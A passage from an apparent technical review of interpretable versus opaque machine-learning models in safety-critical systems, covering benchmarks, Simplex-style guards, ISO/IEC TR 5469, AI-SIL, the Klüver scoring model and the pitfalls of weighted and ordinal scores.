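| LightGBM, a large collection of decision trees | 1,410 | 17% |
| EBM, an interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear models | 988 | 34% |

At these ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The differences in error are smaller. For example, a 21% reduction would lower an EBM's error from 10% to 7.9%.

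LightGBM's gap to the first-placed method grew from 37 points in the 2025 paper to 547 in October 2026. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, which developers train on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. These models take a new dataset's labelled examples as part of their input and make predictions without further training. Rudin's claim that complex and simple models perform about equally well on structured data was more plausible before these models appeared.

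Other studies are more favorable to interpretable models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several kinds of additive model, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability. But Kruschel and colleagues first released their study in 2024, before the latest foundation models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount.

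Simple models' performance may also drop less when conditions change. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests on later data and on groups absent from the training data. On its classification tasks, linear models scored 949 and tuned random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored 962, both well below the leader's 1,405.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually best at predicting quantities. For classification, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. An engineer who tries one interpretable classifier and finds it inaccurate should therefore try several others before concluding that the task needs an opaque model.

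### Accuracy on images

Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. *Transparent AI* (2025) notes that opaque models may have a larger advantage when data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle.

Rudin proposes the prototype network as an interpretable model for classifying images. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of one species of sparrow. It then compares parts of a new image with the prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a label. Because the similarities are part of the calculation, a person can see which prototypes led to the answer. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks her collaborators derived them from.

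This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the developers, and only part of the network is interpretable. An ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities, so, as with a heat map, a person can see which parts of the image mattered but not what the network responded to in them.

### London's reply from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should prefer whichever method testing has shown to be more accurate, even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because theory suggested this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because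 patients can die when diagnosis is less accurate.

London also reinterprets a standard example used to argue for readable models. A neural network trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and many survived as a result. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues that the network had correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He would restrict each model to the exact task on which it has been tested.

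This is good advice for engineers too, but testing can establish much less for the most critical functions. If 10,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain fatal reaction, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3 in 10,000. The same bound on the probability that a safety function fails when called on would fall within SIL 3, if the function acts only on demand. But no practical test can show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours, so London's argument cannot justify an opaque component on its own at that level.

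Test results for learned models may also transfer less well than results for drugs, which is an objection Grote (2023) makes to relying on tested performance. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which one type of machine printed on its images. Tests at the same hospitals could have confirmed the network's accuracy without revealing that it might fail with other equipment.

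London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Aircraft and train control are like bridge building, so there is less justification for using opaque models in them. Recognising pedestrians is more like medicine, because nobody has a theory of what makes an image show a person. A sensible compromise is to use test results to show that a camera component meets a moderate failure-rate target, and to get the remaining safety from parts that people understand. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks explanations.

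### Why trust should rest on the guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how understanding a system lets assessors predict more from the same test results. If they already have strong grounds to believe that the system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a forecast of about 10n more failure-free hours, instead of just an even chance of another n.

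Developers can then build up the evidence in stages. A new aircraft type may need only 100,000 safe hours in its first year, because few are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support that forecast. The first year's record then supports a forecast for the second, and so on. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider that risk acceptable if it meets the safety target throughout.

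The strong prior belief has to come from examining the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for neural networks. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and putting a simpler "guard" around it that engineers can understand and verify. The assurance case then depends mainly on the guard. The alternative "trustworthiness" approach tries to make the learned component itself dependable through careful training and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome that work, but think it does not provide enough assurance when failures must be very rare.

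### How the Simplex pattern works

The Simplex pattern is a common way to build such a guard. It combines an advanced controller, which may be an opaque network, with a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify and a monitor that switches between them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a "geofence", a permitted area of airspace. A delivery drone could use a network to steer and a fallback that brakes it to a hover.

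1. Engineers define the safe states. Here, the drone must be inside the geofence.
2. They build the fallback and work out its recoverable states, meaning those from which it can always keep the drone safe.
3. Several times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position and speed from conventional navigation equipment. It calculates the worst that the network could do before the next check.
4. If the drone would still be in a recoverable state, the monitor lets the network continue. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback.
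5. The monitor returns control to the network only when the drone is well clear of the limit, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

If the drone is at distance d from the fence and flying towards it at speed v, the monitor can leave the network in control as long as

d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2a),

where T is the time between checks, A is the greatest acceleration the network can command, and a is the braking that the fallback can guarantee. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the highest speed the drone could then have reached. At 20 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the limit is about 43 metres. If the position reading can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor should switch at 46.

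If the drone starts in a recoverable state, each check ensures that it will still be in one at the next check. The drone therefore never crosses the fence, whatever the network does, and engineers don't need to explain the network or predict its mistakes. The proof holds only if the braking figure is right in the strongest permitted wind and the monitor and fallback work. It also covers only the fence, so the network could still fly the drone into a crane inside the permitted area.

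Suppose the network would leave the area once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The drone would then escape about once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers could support the first figure with about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing and the second with about 300,000 simulated emergencies. Showing by testing that the network alone achieves 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million hours. This calculation holds only if the situations in which the network fails are no harder for the guard than the simulated ones.

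Sudden interventions can be disruptive, so designers often add a layer between normal control and the emergency safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants use a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that brings the plant back within set limits, and a shutdown system as the last resort. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Similarly, a self-driving car could have a second learned system that steers away from trouble early, with conventional emergency braking as a backup.

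### Safety nets for collision avoidance

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, tests a different safeguard. The study uses simplified relatives of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks researchers have partly verified. A table contains the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters. The team trained networks to reproduce the table, compared their answers with it at every point, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and gives the stored correction if there is one, or the network's answer if there isn't.

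| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined systems take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB. According to the study, a table-based version of the real system takes up at least 4 GiB, and a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while the real system updates its advice about once a second.

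The combined system always agrees with the table at the grid points, even if the network is poor, because a worse network only means more corrections. This guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points, where the original system blends the values at neighbouring points, so rounding to a single point may produce different advice. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table's advice prevents every collision.

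The memory saving is less convincing. Storing one byte of advice for each grid point would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, and would give the same answers without a network. The team expects a more compact format to reduce its vertical system to about 20 MiB. The full-size system would have far more grid points, roughly 1.2 billion for each part of the horizontal version, and the study doesn't test whether safety nets would save memory there.

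The method is useful only where somebody already knows the right answer for every point. A camera can produce too many different images to list, so engineers cannot store a correction for every mistake a pedestrian detector makes.

### When a guard fails

A safeguard needs a safe state to put the system in. A train can usually stop, and a drone can hover until it finds a place to land. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a car that halts in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis obstructing emergency services. Emergency braking also protects against only some accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

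A guard may also depend on the same perception as the component it checks. Suppose a monitor verifies that a car's planned path avoids every pedestrian on the car's internal map. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, that person won't be on the map, and the monitor will approve a path that hits them. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". It never correctly predicted her path, so even a perfectly verified path checker that used its output could not have saved her.

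Giving the guard its own sensors helps, but how much is hard to establish. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in 100 million. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the people the first misses, both will miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove such independence at high levels, because some scenes are difficult for any detector. A guard's task is easier if it treats everything in the road as an obstacle without identifying it, but it may then brake for a cardboard box.

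False alarms can make a cautious guard useless. A monitor that checks a car's path ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the car will brake hard unnecessarily about once every three hours. Passengers would not accept this, and the braking could cause rear-end collisions. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in slow traffic and longer-range sensing with gentler speed control on motorways. The system then needs a dependable way to recognise which conditions apply.

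### Matching the choice to the task

| Task | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Warning of a failing bearing from temperature and vibration | An interpretable model, if it meets the performance requirement |
| Giving advice from a complete table of known answers | The table itself, or a network with stored corrections if this saves memory |
| Steering a drone inside a geofence | An opaque network with a conventional monitor and fallback |
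| Detecting people in front of a slow vehicle in a fenced yard | An opaque detector, with separate obstacle sensors that can stop the vehicle |
| Detecting pedestrians at speed in city traffic | An opaque detector with several layers of protection, but no basis yet for the strictest integrity levels |

In the first case, the engineer should compare the best interpretable model with the best opaque one on dangerous errors in particular, because benchmarks such as TabArena mostly measure average performance. Rudin proposes that suppliers of opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A buyer could require this by contract without waiting for a law. Readability does not make up for an interpretable model's failure to meet the requirement.

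For the last task in the table, changing the task itself may achieve more than changing the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an automated shuttle on its own closed track instead of a shared road. The shuttle then wouldn't need sophisticated perception, and a conventional guard could protect it.

Engineers can also use both approaches in one system. A monitor usually has a narrower task than the component it supervises, and often works with a few physical quantities such as distance and speed. If its limits have to be learned from data, an interpretable model suits it well, because certifiers can read every rule the safety claim depends on.

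## How have the two properties been scored so far?

Engineers could choose more easily between a readable model and a guarded opaque one if they could grade every candidate on one scale. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several grading schemes since about 2022. Most rely on experts to judge explainability by hand and use determinism, complexity or robustness as a proxy for predictability. Nobody appears to have checked any of the grades against failures in service.

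### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives an example classification that produces no number. Engineers make one judgement about the technology and another about its use. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

An AI technology belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards don't fully cover it but additional requirements and methods can cover the rest. It belongs to Class III if no known methods would reduce the risk enough.

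The usage level describes the technology's part in the safety function. Most of the examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make decisions automatically | Diagnosis of a failing sensor |
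| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that proposes braking rules |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool for designing a warning display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often a plant needs its emergency shutdown |
| D | Is outside the safety function and kept separate, so it cannot affect it | A voice assistant on an isolated computer |

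The two judgements together determine how to proceed. Existing standards are enough for Class I technologies at every level, and for all classes at level D. At levels A1 to C, a Class II technology needs a set of requirements suited to the level, and there is no known acceptable way to proceed with a Class III technology. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D.

One component can contain parts from several classes. The ordinary code libraries under a pedestrian detector may be in Class I, while the network is in Class II or III. Explainability affects the class because developers can treat a learned model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. A short list of rules learned from data might qualify. The classification of the detector's network depends on the boundary between Class II and Class III, but the classification table gives no measurable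 limit for it.

Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, criticised a draft of the scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They object that the usage levels ignore the actual risk, so a robot lawnmower that stops for children and a train that brakes for obstacles could both be at level A1. They also object that the class depends only on compliance with safety standards, not on features of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards neglect AI. They would rather start from the properties that the report discusses later, such as a model's complexity.

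The published version does call those properties, including explainability, highly relevant to the classification, but it doesn't explain how much each should count, so the objection still largely applies. A network could also move from Class III to Class II without changing, if somebody invented a better way to verify it. That is reasonable in a guide to what engineers can certify today, but it makes the class a poor measure of the network itself. The scheme's modest aims are partly deliberate. Kindermann (2023) recalls in a mailing-list post, *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, that the safety and AI specialists who worked on the report first had to find a common language.

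In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024) makes a different complaint, that TR 5469 treats AI as a store of knowledge that an ordinary algorithm consults. That description doesn't fit adaptive control, as in NASA's experimental NF-15B aircraft, where a neural network helped control the flight directly. The wording Ladkin quotes differs from the published text, which refers to a model and its parameters, so part of the complaint may apply only to a draft. Ladkin also points out that courts treat such reports as a guide to accepted professional practice, even though the reports contain no requirements.

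### AI-SIL: the required SIL adjusted for complexity

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grade that does take risk into account. Engineers first separate the conventional parts of a function from those that use AI. For each AI part, they combine the SIL assigned by the hazard analysis with two judgements of complexity, one of the entropy of the inputs and one of the non-determinism of the outputs. The result, the AI-SIL, determines how rigorous development and verification must be.

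Entropy measures how varied the inputs are. If input i occurs with probability p_i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A factory press controller with three yes-or-no inputs has an entropy of at most 3 bits. A small black-and-white camera image, with 224 × 224 pixels and 256 levels of grey, has at most about 400,000 bits. Real street scenes have far fewer because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate the exact figure, so engineers would have to estimate which of a few broad bands a task belongs to.

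The effect of the second judgement depends on what counts as non-determinism. A frozen network is normally deterministic in the narrow sense. In a wider sense, a task is non-deterministic if several outputs would be acceptable, as when a car could pass an obstacle on either side. Testers then have no single correct output to compare against.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the principle that a higher SIL requires more rigorous development of conventional software. AI-SIL extends this principle to AI. Adler and Klaes sketched a similar extension in 2022, with separate tables of measures for each kind of AI. They added the condition that the measures for a given SIL should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software. AI-SIL needs the same condition, which is hard to meet because nobody has established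 how effective the AI measures are.

Braband and Schäbe see no need for a new way to determine the required SIL. They argue that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required SIL is the same whether the system uses a neural network or a relay, and only the rules for assessing those components need to change. AI-SIL is compatible with this view because it keeps the assigned SIL and adjusts the work that follows. Any scheme based on SILs also has their weaknesses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, recommends equivalent standards for those models but acknowledges long-standing reservations about SILs.

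A more basic limitation of AI-SIL for choosing a component is that it grades the task more than the candidate. Two pedestrian detectors that use the same camera would get much the same AI-SIL, even if one failed only in fog and the other failed without any pattern. None of the three inputs concerns explainability. The scheme could still influence the design, since replacing the camera with a few distance sensors would lower the entropy and therefore the amount of work.

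### How the Klüver model works

In 2024, Christina Klüver, Anneliesa Greisbach, Michael Kindermann and Bernd Püttmann published a model that does classify each candidate. The user scores how far the candidate meets each of 44 requirements, usually from 0 to 1. The requirements come from safety standards, the AI Act and the authors' experience, and range from coding standards and hazard analysis to determinism, robustness and explanations suited to the audience. The model then outputs the best match among four profiles, for SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and "not suitable". It stops at SIL 3 because the machinery standard it draws on does too.

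The authors wrote the profiles themselves. The SIL 3 profile describes an ideal component that hardly any real one could match, and the profiles for SIL 2 and SIL 1 are less demanding. A small neural network called a Self-Enforcing Network stores the profiles and compares candidates with them. Unlike an ordinary network, it doesn't start from random parameters. The weight that connects requirement a to profile o is

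w_ao = c × v_ao × q_a,

where v_ao is the value of the requirement in the profile, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, c is a learning rate of 0.1, and q_a is the requirement's importance. General requirements have an importance of 0.5. Explainability has an importance of 1, as do the features of the whole system that are decisive for its SIL.

If x_a is the candidate's value for requirement a, the network then gives each profile an activation of

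Σ_a w_ao x_a / (1 + |w_ao x_a|).

When a requirement has a value of 1 in both the profile and the candidate, explainability adds 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and a general requirement adds 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. Explainability, which has double the weight, therefore adds almost twice as much. But a perfect match with the SIL 3 profile has an activation of 2.68, so the explainability entry contributes only about 3%. The list also has separate entries for interpretability and "white box AI", which overlap with explainability and increase its real influence.

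The model also calculates the straight-line distance between the candidate and each profile. If the profile with the highest activation is also the nearest, it is the verdict; otherwise the result is inconclusive. The distance is needed because large values can raise the activation of a profile that the candidate doesn't closely resemble. Since the activation is a sum with one term per requirement, its Shapley values are those terms, and the user can see which requirements lowered the activation.

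### Four candidates and their verdicts

The authors tried the model on four imaginary candidates. This table gives some of the values they entered, followed by the results.

| | Simple deterministic network with explanations | Deep learning without explanations | Deep learning with early work on explanations | Rule-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of hazards and risks | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
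| Explains its results | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Follows coding standards | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Determinism | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Used for diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Complexity | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Diverse design | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Users cannot modify it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Highest activation** | SIL 2 | Not suitable | Not suitable | SIL 3 |
| **Nearest profile** | SIL 2 | Not suitable | SIL 1 | SIL 3 |

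The rule-based algorithm resembles those that monitor mine hoists. It matched SIL 3 with an activation of 2.17, although it had two independent channels and the SIL 3 profile requires three. Deep learning with early work on explanations had conflicting results. Its distance from the SIL 1 profile was 0.85, but its activation was highest for "not suitable", at 1.22.

Deep learning's move from unsuitable to borderline can't be attributed to explanations alone, because several other inputs changed too. Between the second candidate and the third, the value for explanation rises by 0.4, the value for coding standards rises by 0.7, and the values for diversity, diagnostic use and protection from users' changes all rise from 0 to 1. Isolating the effect of explanations would have required changing only the explanation value.

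### Testing the Klüver model

The profiles already assume part of the verdict on deep learning. The SIL 3 profile gives machine learning and deep learning a value of 0, and the stated reason is the strict rules of IEC 61508. The exceptions are expert systems that explain their conclusions, at 1.0, and simple deterministic networks that do so, at 0.4. A candidate labelled as deep learning therefore loses points for SIL 3 whatever its other qualities. One entry among 44 cannot decide the result, but because the model assumes that deep learning is unsuitable, it cannot serve as independent evidence for that conclusion. The assumption is also open to dispute, since Braband and Schäbe read the standard's entry on AI more narrowly.

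Some of the candidates' values are also debatable. Both deep learning candidates got 0 for determinism, although a frozen deep network is normally deterministic. Correcting this would improve their scores but show little about their predictability. The model also has no entry for how well anyone can forecast a component's failures.

A more serious problem is that the first candidate matched SIL 2 even though its value for hazard and risk analysis was 0. Under IEC 61508, that analysis determines which SIL a function needs, so no assessor could accept a component for SIL 2 without it. In the model, good values elsewhere make up for the omission. This candidate is also the same kind of network as the one used to build the model, which is a good reason for others to repeat the exercise, though it doesn't make the verdict wrong.

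The validation consisted of entering the four profiles and confirming that the network recognised each of them. All four distances were 0.00, as they should be when a candidate is identical to a stored profile. This confirms that the software works as intended, but not that a component that matches SIL 2 fails less often than one that matches SIL 1. The same type of network has been tried in other work, including runway recommendations for Frankfurt airport, but those trials don't test the safety profiles either.

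The authors acknowledge that they didn't consult a broad group of experts and cannot rule out subjective influences. They present the model as a basis for others to adapt. It could be useful now as a checklist that shows a developer which requirements are still missing, but its SIL verdicts are much less trustworthy than its lists of gaps.

### Trustworthiness scores from industry

Confiance.ai, a French programme of industrial companies and research institutes, has worked on scores based more on measurement. In a set of slides, Delaborde (2022) cautions that many aspects of trust cannot be measured directly and proposes combining quantitative and qualitative factors into an overall score. The planned next step was to try the score on the programme's own use cases.

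*Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which engineers divide trustworthiness into attributes, find measurable indicators for each, choose test protocols, and combine the results. The paper's illustration covers robustness, uncertainty and monitoring, but not explainability. Uncertainty and monitoring are directly relevant to predictability because they concern whether a component or its monitor can signal that an output may be wrong.

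The unusual part is the rule for combining the scores. In one form of tropical algebra, "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller, and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. A combination of scores s_i with weights w_i then becomes

min_i (w_i + s_i).

If a component scores 90 for robustness, 85 for uncertainty and 30 for monitoring, and every w_i is set to zero, the combined score is 30, the lowest of the three, while the ordinary average is 68. Such a rule would have stopped the Klüver model from granting SIL 2 to a component without a hazard analysis. However, improving the stronger attributes does not raise the score. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a review of such methods, notes that the criteria often overlap or conflict, as effectiveness and explainability may.

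Confiance.ai also ran a challenge in which teams submitted AI components for inspecting welds. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* combines several trust measures into one score and demonstrates this on four fictional submissions, including an ideal one called Solu-Perfect. The organisers wrote the result files for these submissions by hand, so the demonstration can show that the scoring software ranks invented results sensibly, but not that a higher score means fewer missed defects in a factory.

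The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* is based on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used to rank the ways a product can fail. Users rate a list of risks from 0 to 10 for how often each occurs, how much it matters and how easily someone would detect it. The risks are grouped under fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The fixed list makes scores easier to compare, but the ratings remain personal judgements, so two engineers could give the same heat map different marks for explainability.

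### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Apart from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, most of the newer schemes come from outside safety engineering.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes SAFE as a summary of sustainability (robustness to unusual or manipulated data), accuracy, fairness and explainability. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adds a margin of error to the combined score. It applies the method to credit scoring and to an AI agent that makes a series of decisions, and recommends that certificates report how the component measures are correlated.

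A simple case shows why the correlation matters. If a score is the average of k measures, each with standard error s, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard error of the average is

s √{[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k}.

With four measures and s = 4 points, the 95% margin is about ±3.9 points if the measures are independent, but ±6.2 if their correlation ρ is 0.5. Two components five points apart might then be indistinguishable. The margin covers only the uncertainty in measuring the score, so even a very precise score can be unrelated to accidents.

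*AgentAudit* (2026) scores AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, from 0 to 100. It combines ten measures with fixed weights, such as 0.15 for following instructions and 0.08 for security. If security, execution integrity or faithfulness to the tools' results falls below 30, the total cannot exceed 30. An agent with 20 for security and 90 for everything else would have a weighted average of 84.4 but a final score of 30. The cap is a simple way to stop an average from hiding a critical failure, though the ten measures include neither explainability nor predictability. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* cites another composite score for agents, by Rabanser and others, and argues that designers should declare and justify their weights because no single set suits every use.

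*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a questionnaire that explicitly scores predictability, but only as people perceive it. The correlation between these scores and how well participants could actually predict a system was only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate analysis, the ratings did help to predict who would be correct. Correlation is symmetric, so this second result must come from something the simple comparison misses, such as a curved relationship or other variables in the analysis. The questionnaire could help display designers, but an operator's feeling that a system is predictable is no substitute for measuring forecast errors, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes. TR 5469, AI-SIL and the Klüver model don't measure forecast errors either.

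### No check against failures in service

To validate any of these schemes, somebody would have to score a set of components before use, record their dangerous failures afterwards, and check whether components with better scores had fewer of them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and in some fields it isn't yet possible. Railways, for example, don't use AI in functions with high safety integrity levels, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, so they have no service record of it there.

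Even with a record, the comparison would be slow. A thousand components running continuously for a year log about 8.8 million hours. In that time they would have between one and nine dangerous failures at SIL 2, and probably none at SIL 3. Researchers would need larger fleets or have to start with less critical functions, where failures are common enough to count.

An easier test would check whether the scores are consistent. Several teams could independently enter values for the same component into the Klüver model and compare the results. If one team's values matched the component to SIL 1 and another's matched it to SIL 3, the scores would be too inconsistent to justify waiting for the accident records.

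## How could an engineer build a score that can be defended?

None of the published scoring schemes has a record against real failures, so an engineer who has to choose a component now must justify each number in the score separately. The safest approach is to derive minimum requirements from the hazard analysis, reject every candidate that falls short, and use a weighted score only to compare the rest. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead combines quality, relevance and time into a single value to make perception systems easy to compare, but the ranking such a value produces can depend heavily on how its parts are weighted.

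### Three candidates and two sets of weights

Suppose engineers want a component that stops a machine when somebody comes too close. They score three candidates from 0 to 1 on each property, then multiply each score by its property's weight and add the results. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Rule-based algorithm | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
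| Predictability | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Explainability | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.685 |
| Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.770 | 0.859 |

The rules score highest with the first set of weights, and the second set reverses the ranking. If the engineers instead require scores of at least 0.70 for performance and 0.60 for predictability, only the small network qualifies.

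A weighted sum would rarely choose the small network, because its scores are roughly midway between those of the rules and the large network. A candidate exactly midway could never beat both, since its total would always be the average of theirs. If every combination of weights is equally likely, the rules score highest in about 83% of cases, the large network in 15% and the small network in 3%.

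### What the weights mean

A weighted sum lets a good score on one criterion compensate for a poor score on another, as the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for UK officials, points out. With the second set of weights, a gain of 0.05 in performance makes up for a loss of 0.40 in predictability. Few safety engineers would knowingly accept that trade. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that people usually choose weights as if they measured importance, but weights in a sum measure how much of one criterion can substitute for another.

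A property's influence on the total also depends on how widely the candidates differ in it. In the first set, performance has 2.5 times the weight of explainability, but the candidates differ by at most 0.38 in performance and 0.65 in explainability. These differences can change the totals by at most 0.19 and 0.13, so performance has only about 1.5 times as much influence as explainability. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes a correction that gives each measure its intended share of the variation in the total.

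Decision analysts deal with this problem by swing weighting. They ask people how much it matters to go from the worst to the best level of each criterion, rather than how important the criterion sounds. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, another UK guide, uses the example of a family car. If all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it barely helps to distinguish them. This makes sense if all the cars are safe enough, but if they are all dangerous, swing weighting will still rank one of them first. Only a minimum safety requirement would reject them all.

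Both guides allow analysts to eliminate options that miss a minimum before they calculate any totals. Minimums have a weakness, since a candidate at 0.69 fails and one at 0.70 passes. Lowering the performance minimum to 0.60 would bring back the rules, which would then win with the first set of weights. A minimum therefore needs as much justification as a weight. A hazard analysis can often justify a performance minimum, but it does not show how much performance a given amount of explainability is worth.

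### Arithmetic on grades

A score such as 0.55 for explainability often starts as a grade, such as "poor", "fair" or "good". Grades can be put in order, but they don't show how far apart they are. If an engineer numbers these three grades 1, 2 and 3 and adds them up, a candidate with one poor and one good grade ties with a candidate that has two fair grades. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 4, the first candidate wins by 5 to 4, and if they are 1, 3 and 4, the second wins by 6 to 5. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, suggests labelling the grades with letters to make the problem obvious, since nobody can say what B times C means. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that a sum also treats steps on different scales alike, even though each grade may mean ten times more failures than the last on one scale and only slightly more on another.

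Multiplying grades can hide large differences. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), experts usually multiply their grades for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* compares a radiotherapy clinic's records with published grades for one failure, inaccurate outlines of organs in treatment plans. The clinic's figures for detection and frequency were both 10, and most cases were trivial, with a severity of about 2. The published grades were 5, 6 and 6.2. The products are similar, 200 and 186, although the clinic's figures describe constant small mistakes and the published grades describe rarer, more harmful ones.

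PTCOG (2026), an international group for particle therapy, multiplies grades in its own risk assessment but acknowledges that neither multiplying grades nor averaging them across raters has a formal justification. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, criticizes the common table that combines a frequency grade and a severity grade into a risk level. Typical tables may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild, as they often do.

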